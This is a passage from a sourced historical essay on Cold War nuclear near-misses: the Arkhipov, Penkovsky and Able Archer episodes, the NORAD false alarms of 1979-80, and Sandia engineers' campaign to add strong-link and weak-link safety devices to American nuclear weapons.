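A nuclear explosion at sea might not have led to a general nuclear war. A retired American admiral told Burr that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons, and its carriers had nuclear depth charges on board. But any wider attack would have been up to Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who were both desperate to avoid one. Earlier that day, without Moscow's approval, two Soviet generals in Cuba had ordered their forces to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane. Kennedy's military chiefs took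 the attack for a deliberate escalation and recommended air strikes and an invasion, but he turned them down. He would have found it much harder to hold back after a nuclear attack on his fleet.

Arkhipov probably helped to prevent the use of a nuclear weapon, but nobody knows what would have followed if he had failed. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", which is what Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, told reporters when the story came out in 2002 (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*).

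### A telephone call in Moscow

On 2 November 1962, six days after the confrontation, Gervase Cowell answered his telephone in Moscow and heard someone breathing. Cowell worked for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and handled Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was spying for Britain and the United States. They had agreed that if the Soviet Union was about to attack, Penkovsky would call, breathe three times, and do the same again a minute later. Beachcombing (2010), a history blogger who cites Cowell's obituary, writes that Cowell received this signal and did not pass the warning on.

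He was right not to believe it. The Soviet authorities had arrested Penkovsky on 22 October, so somebody else had made the call or forced him to make it. Spyscape's *Cuban Missile Crisis* reports one theory that Penkovsky got his captors to send the signal by misleading them about what it meant.

The Daily Beast's *The Spy Who Saved The World—Then Tried To Destroy It* presents the call as an attempt to provoke a Western nuclear attack that almost succeeded. It seems unlikely to have come that close. If Cowell had reported the call, his ambassador and then the British and American governments would have had to decide what to make of it. They could have compared it with what else they knew about Soviet forces, and Khrushchev had already agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba.

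Cowell may not have been the only person who could have raised the alarm. Spyscape describes a wider warning plan that also involved the CIA, a chalk mark on a telephone pole and a hiding place for messages. His silence spared two nervous governments a false alarm at a bad time, but there is little reason to think it prevented a war.

### Why Able Archer 83 could look like an attack

Twenty-one years later, the danger was that the Soviet Union would mistake a NATO exercise for real preparations for nuclear war. Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. In the 1983 script, a thinly disguised Soviet bloc called "Orange" invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. NATO, or "Blue", responded with nuclear strikes, then launched more when the first ones failed to stop Orange. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November and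 involved headquarters staff but no troops on the ground.

An outsider, however, would have seen Able Archer as the end of a much larger operation. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) describes several features that set it apart from a routine exercise. The United States had just flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 radio-silent flights. During Able Archer itself, commanders moved to their alternate war headquarters and tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some participants mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights "strikes" in messages that Soviet eavesdroppers could have heard.

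A British intelligence report of March 1984 identified another change. In earlier years, the imaginary forces had started the exercise at full alert. In 1983, messages moved them up from normal readiness one stage at a time, as a government preparing for war would do. But NATO's own summary noted that the 1983 exercise contained less nuclear activity than earlier ones.

The Soviet military reacted strongly. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in a secret report based on more than 75 interviews. Extracts published by the National Security Archive (2016) describe more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, far more than during earlier exercises. From 4 to 10 November, Warsaw Pact air forces (those of the Soviet Union and its allies) stopped all other flying, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear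 weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

### Perroots leaves the alert level alone

Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe, told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was unusual Soviet activity and that it was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether they should raise the real alert level of American forces. Perroots advised him to wait and watch because there was not enough evidence to justify raising it.

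Raising American readiness would have been an ordinary precaution, but possibly a very dangerous one. Soviet commanders who already suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack would have seen real American aircraft preparing for war. They might then have raised their own readiness further, which would have seemed to confirm American fears.

Perroots came to think that he had been lucky. In January 1989, as he was retiring, he circulated a memorandum in the government in which he asked what might have happened if he and Minter had responded with an alert of their own. Two senior CIA officials accepted part of his concern and wrote that without better warning from Washington, "another officer in his position" might recommend a precautionary alert with serious consequences. This is unusually direct evidence about whether another officer would have acted differently, because the officials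 knew how such decisions worked and had no obvious reason to flatter him. The Board also praised his restraint.

In "The Censored History of Able Archer 83", the National Security Archive (2025) reported that the State Department had deleted 15 pages from its published history of American foreign policy, including Perroots's memorandum and the CIA's reply. The deletion followed court rulings that let the CIA withhold the original memorandum. The Archive posted copies of the missing pages, but the CIA has not released the originals.

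### Was there a war scare?

The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to strike first or to counterattack. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, argued that historians had relied too much on American sources. In their own records, the East German and Czechoslovak militaries treated Able Archer as an exercise whose script they largely knew in advance. Several Soviet commanders later denied any real fear of attack. They included General Yesin of the missile forces, who had recalled how much missile officers worried that the leadership would decide too slowly. General Batenin of the General Staff said that the Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear release circuits and expected to recognise a real order.

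Miles also questioned how serious the Soviet alert was. It covered only selected air units, and American analysts had argued in 1984 that a government expecting nuclear war would have alerted far more of its forces. He saw no proof that the aircraft on alert carried live nuclear weapons. The Board had access to the 1984 analysis and called it overconfident.

The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Retired generals may not want to admit that an exercise frightened them, and East German officers may not have known what the Soviet General Staff was thinking. The Board knew a good deal about Soviet movements but had to infer the motives behind them. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the General Staff, gave some support to each view in 1990. He did not remember Able Archer and had felt no immediate threat of war, but he considered NATO's autumn exercises the most dangerous and had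 thought the United States might start a war. Perhaps some Soviet commanders took serious precautions while their leaders did not expect an attack that week.

This makes Perroots's decision hard to judge. If Miles is right, an American alert would probably have caused only a few unpleasant days. If the Board is right, Perroots avoided a real danger without knowing how worried the Soviets were. He had thought their interest in the exercise was normal. Either way, he was an adviser, and Minter could have overruled him. A war would also have required Soviet leaders to misread the American alert and decide to strike.

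The protection offered by that last step depends on Soviet launch policy. Podvig's reconstruction suggests that the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. CIA analysts, in a study included in the Archive's 2025 posting, attributed to them a policy of launch on warning and a strong preference for striking first. If the analysts were right, raising the alert would have been much riskier.

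### Missing barriers

In all three cases, people had to interpret the other side's behaviour and could not ask about it. The explanation of the American signals never reached the submarines, Cowell could not call back a man in prison, and Soviet officers could listen to NATO's exercise but not question the people running it. No lock would have stopped Savitsky's crew from firing, Cowell from reporting the call or Minter from raising the alert.

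B-59 was the only case with almost no later checks and almost no time. Savitsky, the submarine's captain, had moments to decide whether the aircraft were attacking him, while Perroots could watch Soviet forces for days in 1983. This difference matters more than how brave or clever the officers were. Arkhipov only had to notice a flashing light and say so, but hardly anyone else could have corrected Savitsky before the submarine dived.

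Better communication would have made each decision less important. If the notice about the depth charges had reached B-59, Savitsky would have had much less reason to think war had started. Some American officials drew a similar lesson from Able Archer, and by the spring of 1984 were suggesting that Washington tell Moscow about nuclear exercises in advance.

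## What stopped the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, computer faults at NORAD put a Soviet missile attack on American warning screens. Each time, officers compared the screens with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and ended the alarm before anyone asked the president for a decision. Only the men beside the captain of B-59 could correct him, but the American officers could telephone other command posts and look at some of the sensor data themselves, so the outcome probably did not depend on any one of them. In the best-known story about an individual in these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, held off waking Carter until he had confirmation, but this probably did not happen as he told it.

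### Three levels of conference call

Four command posts judged warnings together: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, they held a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators who investigated the June alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of call.

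A missile display conference involved the duty officers, who had to work out whether the data were real. NORAD's commander could end the process there by judging that there was no threat. If he thought there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer. They could order preliminary steps to help American forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but no warning had led to one by October 1980.

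Carter had rehearsed a missile attack conference in October 1977. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, told the National Security Archive that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. Brzezinski then told the Pentagon to limit the number of participants.

SAC's duty officer had orders to send bomber crews to their aircraft at any sign of an attack, without waiting for a conference, because the bombers would have only minutes to escape. This did not commit anyone to a strike, but a false alarm could move part of the nuclear force before anyone had checked the warning.

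### Test data on the live screens

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the November alarm in a memo to Carter. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, passed the memo on so that the president could read the full version.

The alarm began at about 8:50 a.m. Colorado time, when a simulated attack from a computer test appeared on NORAD's live display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, and Brown wrote that more than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines. NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false, so they began the procedure for responding to a mass attack, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

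Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed evidence that did not fit a real attack. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles. Staff at NORAD began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The test data ran for three minutes, and the conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

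Sources disagree about what NORAD concluded. According to a headline on the Archive's 2020 collection of documents, NORAD decided after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that after eight minutes NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. The second version fits Brown's memo much better. It also fits what NORAD officers told Senator Hart that December, that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. The headline may have left out the word "no" by mistake.

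Before the alarm ended, ten fighters took off, along with the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war. The president was not on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow fed a simulated attack into the live display, and engineers could not reproduce the failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake as a distortion. Months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused the error. Individual officers caught it, but a budget decision had helped make it possible, because NORAD had earlier asked for a separate testing computer and been turned down for lack of funds.

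### A faulty chip and three sets of numbers

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still followed his orders and sent the bomber crews to start their engines. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that this took less than two minutes. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft.

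Six minutes after the first alarm, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference. That screen then showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then raised the call to a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening that conference set off the standard precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The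 president's airborne command post had already taxied into position before the duty officer told it to stop. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper by Budura (1980), adds that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of missiles too. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first alarm.

The cause was a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip, in the device that prepared these messages, randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display never showed the false missiles because it received its data by another route, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to the other posts.

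The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, too briefly for anyone to act. After 3 June, engineers ran the live system in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur so they could find the fault. It recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and the software check they had installed to catch it failed. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly said that it had no confidence in the displays, and the incident did not go beyond a missile display conference. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the president's airborne command post did not move this time.

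### Did Brzezinski wait to wake the president?

Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, described the night call in a 1996 memoir, based on what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on the way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, and said he would wait for confirmation before calling Carter. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

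Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests he meant the November alarm, and the Archive's 2012 account dated the call to 9 November. UPI (2019) put the whole alarm at 3 a.m. But the November alarm came in the morning, when Brzezinski was probably not in bed, and the conference rejected it in under six minutes, which leaves little time for three calls. Brown's memo does not mention a call, and newspapers reported at the time that nobody had told senior officials about the warning. The Archive suggested in 2012 that officials had hidden Brzezinski's call from reporters, but there may have been no call that day.

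Documents that the Archive published in 2020 point towards 3 June 1980 instead. That alarm began in the middle of the night and lasted half an hour. Odom wrote afterwards that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie". The figure of 2,200 also looks like the output of a chip that put 2s among zeros. But the chip could not have produced 250, and nobody blamed the June alarm on exercise tapes. Odom had also taken a warning call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 and told Brzezinski later that day. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged two or even three alarms.

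The story would be weak evidence for individual judgement even if it were accurate. Brzezinski did not doubt the warning. In Gates's account, he was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. He sensibly waited for confirmation, but data from the other sensors ended the alarm. His waiting would have prevented a war only if Carter would otherwise have ordered a strike in the few minutes before Odom's third call.

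### How often did this happen?

Officers had a lot of practice at rejecting false warnings. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground could look like missile engines to the satellites' heat sensors. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats, or one possible threat every two or three days. NORAD spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980.

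Only four warnings in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference. Two came from the computer faults of 9 November and 3 June, and the third came from a falling rocket body. The fourth came from a Soviet training exercise in March 1980, when submarines launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, but by then SAC had already changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post had started to roll.

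The records for earlier years are less complete. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced a collection of documents on false alerts and conference calls from 1977 to 1980. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (June 1978) recorded a seven-minute threat assessment conference caused by a computer mistake at a radar station, the third such conference that year.

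This practice probably made officers quicker to spot an error, but it could also make them slower to believe a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent that delay. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after the command posts decided the June data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that arrived just after a computer error. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought officials had become complacent about false alerts.

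### Which display should an officer believe?

Checking the sensor data could expose the errors of November 1979 and June 1980 because the faults were in the computers that processed or passed on that data. The satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars sent data straight to all four command posts, so SAC and the Pentagon could compare NORAD's reports with it. But data from the other radars, including those that would track intercontinental missiles, reached the posts outside NORAD only through NORAD, so they could not check it independently. Petrov and his superiors had a harder problem in 1983, because the Soviet satellite itself had produced the false signal.

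More depended on the duty officer when the false warning came from a sensor. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported with "high confidence" that a submarine missile would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. It had detected a falling rocket body. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call with Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

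This decision was sound, and it is a better documented example of individual discretion than Brzezinski's call, but it probably did not change the outcome. Odom wrote that the White House could have put Carter on the line instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision. For the opposite choice to have led to nuclear war, a president would have had to order a nuclear strike over a single missile that seemed to be heading for the sea.

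Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. In a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Reginald Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in a decision to retaliate. The comparison seems right for the alarms that actually happened. Several people at several posts rejected them within minutes, so replacing any one officer would probably have changed little.

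The system might not have worked as well in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that false alarms could have been much more dangerous during a confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The second possibility was plausible, because on 6 March 1980 test data again entered the warning system as real, and the Soviet training launches followed little more than a week later.

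Soviet officers might also have seen the American precautions and responded with their own. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter after the November alarm that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom explained in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* that he thought the message was propaganda. But when reporters asked in 1980 whether the two sides' alerts could set each other off, an American defense official could only say that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

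American war plans had also begun to rely more on quick decisions, gaining a launch-on-warning option in the late 1970s. Odom argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough for this option and that the Pentagon should cancel it, but the National Security Archive found that officials disregarded his advice. The warning systems did not make the launch decision, but under this option a president might have had to act on their alarms.

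### What the military repaired

Brown told Carter in November 1979 that the risk of a repeat was gone, because staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone first. But test data got through twice within four months. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a new radar mistook a simulated target for a real one on 5 March, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position the next day. The new precautions still helped. For the second test, staff had given the command posts 72 hours' notice and opened a voice line between them, so everyone recognised the error immediately and no forces moved.

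The repairs after June 1980 were more thorough. NORAD switched to a backup computer, added checks for errors in outgoing messages, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. It also stopped using the attack-report format to test its lines. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data before sending crews to their bombers. The separate test centre, which NORAD could not get money for before the November alarm, began work in September 1980.

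Hart and Goldwater thought the deeper problem was management. Four air force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and the military had to buy its computers under the same rules that applied to payroll computers. NORAD's main system was designed in 1968 but entered service only in 1979. The GAO, Congress's auditor, disagreed about the buying rules and found nothing in them that would delay the planned replacements.

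Odom wanted changes that went beyond the computers. In a June 1980 memo, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he called for an outside commission because he did not think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should investigate alone. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had started. He wanted forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond when he chose and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

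## How did a few engineers make American nuclear weapons safer?

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American nuclear weapons. Between 1968 and 1990, a group of engineers there tried to make sure that a bomb in a crash or a fire could not produce a nuclear explosion. They had years to work and changed the weapons themselves, whereas the officers who dealt with false alarms had minutes to act and could affect only one event. The engineers got their safety devices into most new weapons fairly quickly, partly because the designs needed the approval of one of them, Bob Peurifoy. He had no such power over weapons already on bombers, and the last of the types that worried him stayed on alert for almost 16 years after Sandia's first formal warning.

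### One switch over North Carolina

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. Each had a yield of four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Sandia staff wrote two reports on the accident the next month, and the government released much fuller versions in 2021.

According to the National Security Archive (2022), which republished the reports, one bomb behaved almost as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. As the aircraft broke apart, it pulled out the bomb's safing pins. The parachute opened, an internal battery came on, and the arming sequence continued until it reached the arm/safe switch, which was set to "safe". The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its sequence stopped earlier.

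The arm/safe switch worked at Goldsboro, but the other three switches in the sequence had already operated. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), the journalist says that identical arm/safe switches later turned out to be defective. The earlier steps had given little protection because they responded to conditions that occur when a bomb leaves an aircraft, and the aircraft's break-up created similar conditions. The break-up therefore defeated several barriers at once, and by then nobody could intervene.

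### One in a million of what?

Before 1968, the military typically required that the chance of a component failure causing a premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a million. William Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968 to 1985, recalled in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) that nobody had specified whether this meant per weapon, per year or per something else. His history is the main source for the engineers' campaign, though he was on one side of it and admits that others might tell parts of it differently.

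Stevens credits Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, with working out what the requirement might imply. If it applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the chance of an accidental detonation somewhere in the stockpile was about 10,000 × 0.000001, or one in a hundred, which no politician could have defended. The stockpile actually peaked in 1967 at more than 31,000 weapons, which would make the chance about one in thirty.

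In March 1968 Walske issued two limits on the chance of a premature detonation. In normal conditions, such as storage and routine handling, it must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per warhead per accident. Across 10,000 weapons, the first limit allows a total chance of one in 100,000, which Stevens thought was probably acceptable.

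The total risk under the second limit depends on how many accidents happen. Schlosser obtained a Pentagon document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between 1957 and 1967. Most were minor, but even if each had been a severe accident involving one warhead that barely met the new limit, the combined chance of a detonation would have been only about one in a thousand. According to Stevens, Sandia's designers had already been aiming for one in a million per accident. But nobody had good evidence that the warheads met that figure. Schlosser told Drollette that Peurifoy and Stevens had never seen the Pentagon document until he showed it to them decades later.

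### Strong links and weak links

Stevens's department started work in July 1968, a few months after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. Stevens had about half a dozen engineers and money for two years. As he remembered the deal, they would either make weapons safer by orders of magnitude or go back to ordinary development work.

The engineers distrusted the usual way of proving a weapon safe. Contractors multiplied estimated failure rates and reported chances as low as one in a hundred billion, although no accident data could support such numbers. To test whether a complete analysis was possible, the department modelled an imaginary electric stove with about as many switching functions as an early nuclear weapon. The computer runs suggested far more failure paths than anyone could examine.

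Meanwhile, Stan Spray's group in the department worked with materials specialists to study how heat affects weapon parts. They found that the plastic around a circuit board chars in a fire and starts to conduct electricity. Current can then flow between wires that the designer had kept apart, so nobody can predict from the circuit diagram what a burning bomb will do.

By mid-1969, the engineers had worked out how to make one small part of the bomb predictable. They enclosed the parts that fire the detonators in an "exclusion region", a barrier that keeps stray electricity out. Power can get in only through strong links, switches built to keep the circuit broken even in a severe accident. A strong link closes only when it receives a unique signal, a pattern of pulses that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Peurifoy had suggested such signals in 1966. Older safety switches responded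 to a plain 28-volt current, which a damaged aircraft could easily supply.

A hot enough fire would eventually destroy a strong link too. The engineers therefore put weak links inside the region. These are parts that the bomb needs to explode and that fail at a lower temperature, so the bomb is already disabled by the time the strong link gives way. The engineers could make this argument without knowing how likely a fire is or tracing every path through the wiring. Stevens wanted to be able to put the parts on a table, say how each would behave, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong.

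### The Fowler Letter

The charred circuit boards led immediately to a change in one warhead, built for a guided bomb called the Walleye. Sandia had just finished developing it, and the factory had made about five when the tests showed that its circuits were vulnerable. Sandia's managers urged the government to halt production and recall the finished warheads, and engineers added fuses to fix the problem. It was much harder to get anyone to fix weapons already in service.

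Peurifoy became director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the older weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk, and he and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, proposed fitting them with the new devices. In February 1974 they took the plan to Sandia's top managers, whose reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two other vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the laboratory should spend the money on research. In April Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed and produced nuclear weapons, but he took no action.

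On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in writing. He recommended that the government retire or retrofit seven types of weapon over the next ten years and replace four more with new designs. Until then, he wanted it to keep these weapons off alert aircraft, which stood loaded and ready for take-off, except on missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". He also asked it to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk.

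The government responded with studies, which Stevens called mostly delaying tactics. But he praised the technical quality of the largest study, and in 1977 a Sandia colleague, Dick Brodie, used it to draw up a schedule for dealing with the worst weapons first. In March 1979 the Pentagon agreed that the stockpile should be improved, but it approved only two of the proposed retrofits. It asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and wanted to leave out 17.

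The engineers also began giving the "burned-board briefing", in which Spray showed visitors weapon parts that had been through fires and crushing. Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear weapons official, were reportedly furious. By 1985 the engineers had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people, including about 800 from outside Sandia, and by 1990 the total audience had reached about 5,000. Brodie was a colonel on Cotter's staff when the briefings began, and they won him over early. Soon afterwards he got the Pentagon to require a less sensitive explosive in the one new bomb then in development. He joined Sandia after leaving the Air Force.

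### What Peurifoy's job let him do

A new bomb or warhead could not enter the stockpile until Sandia released it, and Peurifoy had to sign the release. Schlosser writes in his 2013 book *Command and Control* that Peurifoy refused to sign for any new weapon without the safety devices. The first bombs to have them entered service in the second half of the 1970s, when most of the weapons in Fowler's letter still lacked them.

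Peurifoy also stretched his authority. Schlosser reports that when Strategic Air Command agreed to put coded locks on its bombs, its aircraft needed new control boxes from Sandia. Peurifoy quietly had his engineers build a unique signal generator into the boxes, so that the bombers would be ready for safer bombs.

Operators could still undo some of this work. The B61-5 bomb had the new devices, but the F-4 fighter meant to carry it was too old to send all the right signals. The Air Force therefore required a switch on the outside of the bomb that bypassed one of its two safety components, and proposed to leave the bypass on whenever the aircraft was on alert. Sandia objected in December 1977, pointing out that F-4s had recently sent stray voltages to their bombs and had once operated a safety component. Officials approved the rules anyway. Sandia's representative recorded his disagreement,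 but he and his colleagues did not press it, partly because the F-4 would soon stop carrying nuclear weapons.

### The case for leaving the old weapons alone

The military had practical reasons to be wary of safety devices, which, like coded locks, can stop a weapon from working in a war. In the 1960s, according to Schlosser, a safety mechanism in the W47 submarine warhead failed so badly that the Navy had almost no confidence that the warheads would explode, and it eventually had to replace them all. Batteries in the early coded locks also ran down without warning.

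Cost was another problem. Schlosser gives an estimate of $360 million for retrofitting the Air Force's two most common types of bomb, or roughly $100,000 per bomb, and the Pentagon did not want to take that money from new weapons. It could reasonably argue that replacing the old weapons would solve the safety problem anyway, and for most of the types Fowler had listed, it eventually did. The Air Force also improved firefighting at its bomber bases. No American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and serious accidents had become much rarer since the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert in 1968.

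Some of the resistance was about pride and territory. When Sandia introduced earlier safety devices in the late 1950s, its staff called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The services had custody of the weapons and did not think a laboratory should tell them how to use those weapons.

These objections were better reasons to choose carefully between retrofitting and replacing the doubtful weapons than to keep them on alert in the meantime. Fowler had asked the Air Force to load these particular weapons only when it really needed to, not to give up its bombers.

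### Two accidents in one week

On 15 September 1980, an engine caught fire on a B-52 carrying 12 nuclear weapons at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later told a closed Senate hearing that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than the Chernobyl reactor disaster. He mainly meant the spread of plutonium, which can happen without a nuclear explosion if a bomb's ordinary explosive burns or detonates.

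Three days later, a maintenance worker in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool that punctured a fuel tank on a Titan II missile. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing one airman and injuring 21 other people. The explosion threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

The Damascus accident did not prove Peurifoy's point, because Fowler's list covered only weapons carried by aircraft and the Titan II was launched from the ground. Its warhead also survived an enormous explosion. The Grand Forks accident was much closer to what he had warned about. The plane's load included missiles with the W69 warhead, which was on the list, and the wind kept them safe. Even so, the Air Force kept loading those missiles onto its bombers for nearly ten more years.

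### How the last weapons came off alert

In 1988 the Energy Department, which by then ran the weapons programme, commissioned a review of how it managed nuclear safety. Stevens thought this was partly because an official there wanted to introduce the probability calculations that Sandia's safety engineers distrusted. But Peurifoy became the review's technical adviser, and its chairman, Gordon Moe, was a former Sandia engineer who had worked in the White House. Moe's panel used the W69 as its main example of bad management and concluded that the risk of an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until someone dealt with it. Moe briefed officials in both departments, but no action followed.

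On 26 April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while he was in New Mexico to campaign for a fellow senator. Peurifoy briefed him on weapon safety, and Glenn asked whether the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Watkins did not, and Glenn, who was about to travel with him, promised to raise it. Watkins soon asked Moe for a briefing, and Moe insisted that Peurifoy come too. Peurifoy's immediate superior refused to pay for the trip. Al Narath, who had opposed the retrofits in 1974 and was now Sandia's president, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day but eventually let him go.

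Watkins took the matter to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, and their departments began another study. In May 1990, after the heads of the weapons laboratories had testified to Congress, the *Washington Post* reported that the missiles were still on alert. Cheney temporarily took them off alert in June, and Congress appointed three physicists to investigate.

Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who commissioned the departments' study, had insisted that it estimate numerical probabilities, although Sandia argued that nobody could calculate how the old hardware would behave. In July the study still supported Sandia's conclusion that the W69 was not safe enough, but Sandia's own risk specialists had done much of the analysis, so it was not a fully independent check. Cheney made the ban permanent in December.

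### Did the loss of a strong civilian agency cause the delay?

Congress abolished the AEC just as the dispute began, and the agency's weapons work passed to a short-lived energy research agency in 1975 and to the Energy Department in 1977. The AEC had sometimes stood up to the military. For example, when a safety review found that a crew member could tamper with a Polaris missile's circuits and launch it, an AEC official, Richard Shay, rejected the Navy's proposed fix as inadequate. A senior Pentagon official agreed with him, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes, according to the National Security Archive's account, which draws on Stevens's history.

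Stevens thought the civilian side weakened in the late 1970s. Nuclear weapons ranked lower in the Energy Department, which dealt with all kinds of energy, Congress had closed the special committee that oversaw them, and several longtime safety advocates had retired. After Sandia objected to the F-4 rules, the department told it to stop replying directly to headquarters. In 1987 Congress created a joint council to oversee nuclear weapons, but acting officials held the department's seat for most of the first three and a half years. One of them, Troy Wade, never answered Peurifoy's letter asking for the council to visit Sandia.

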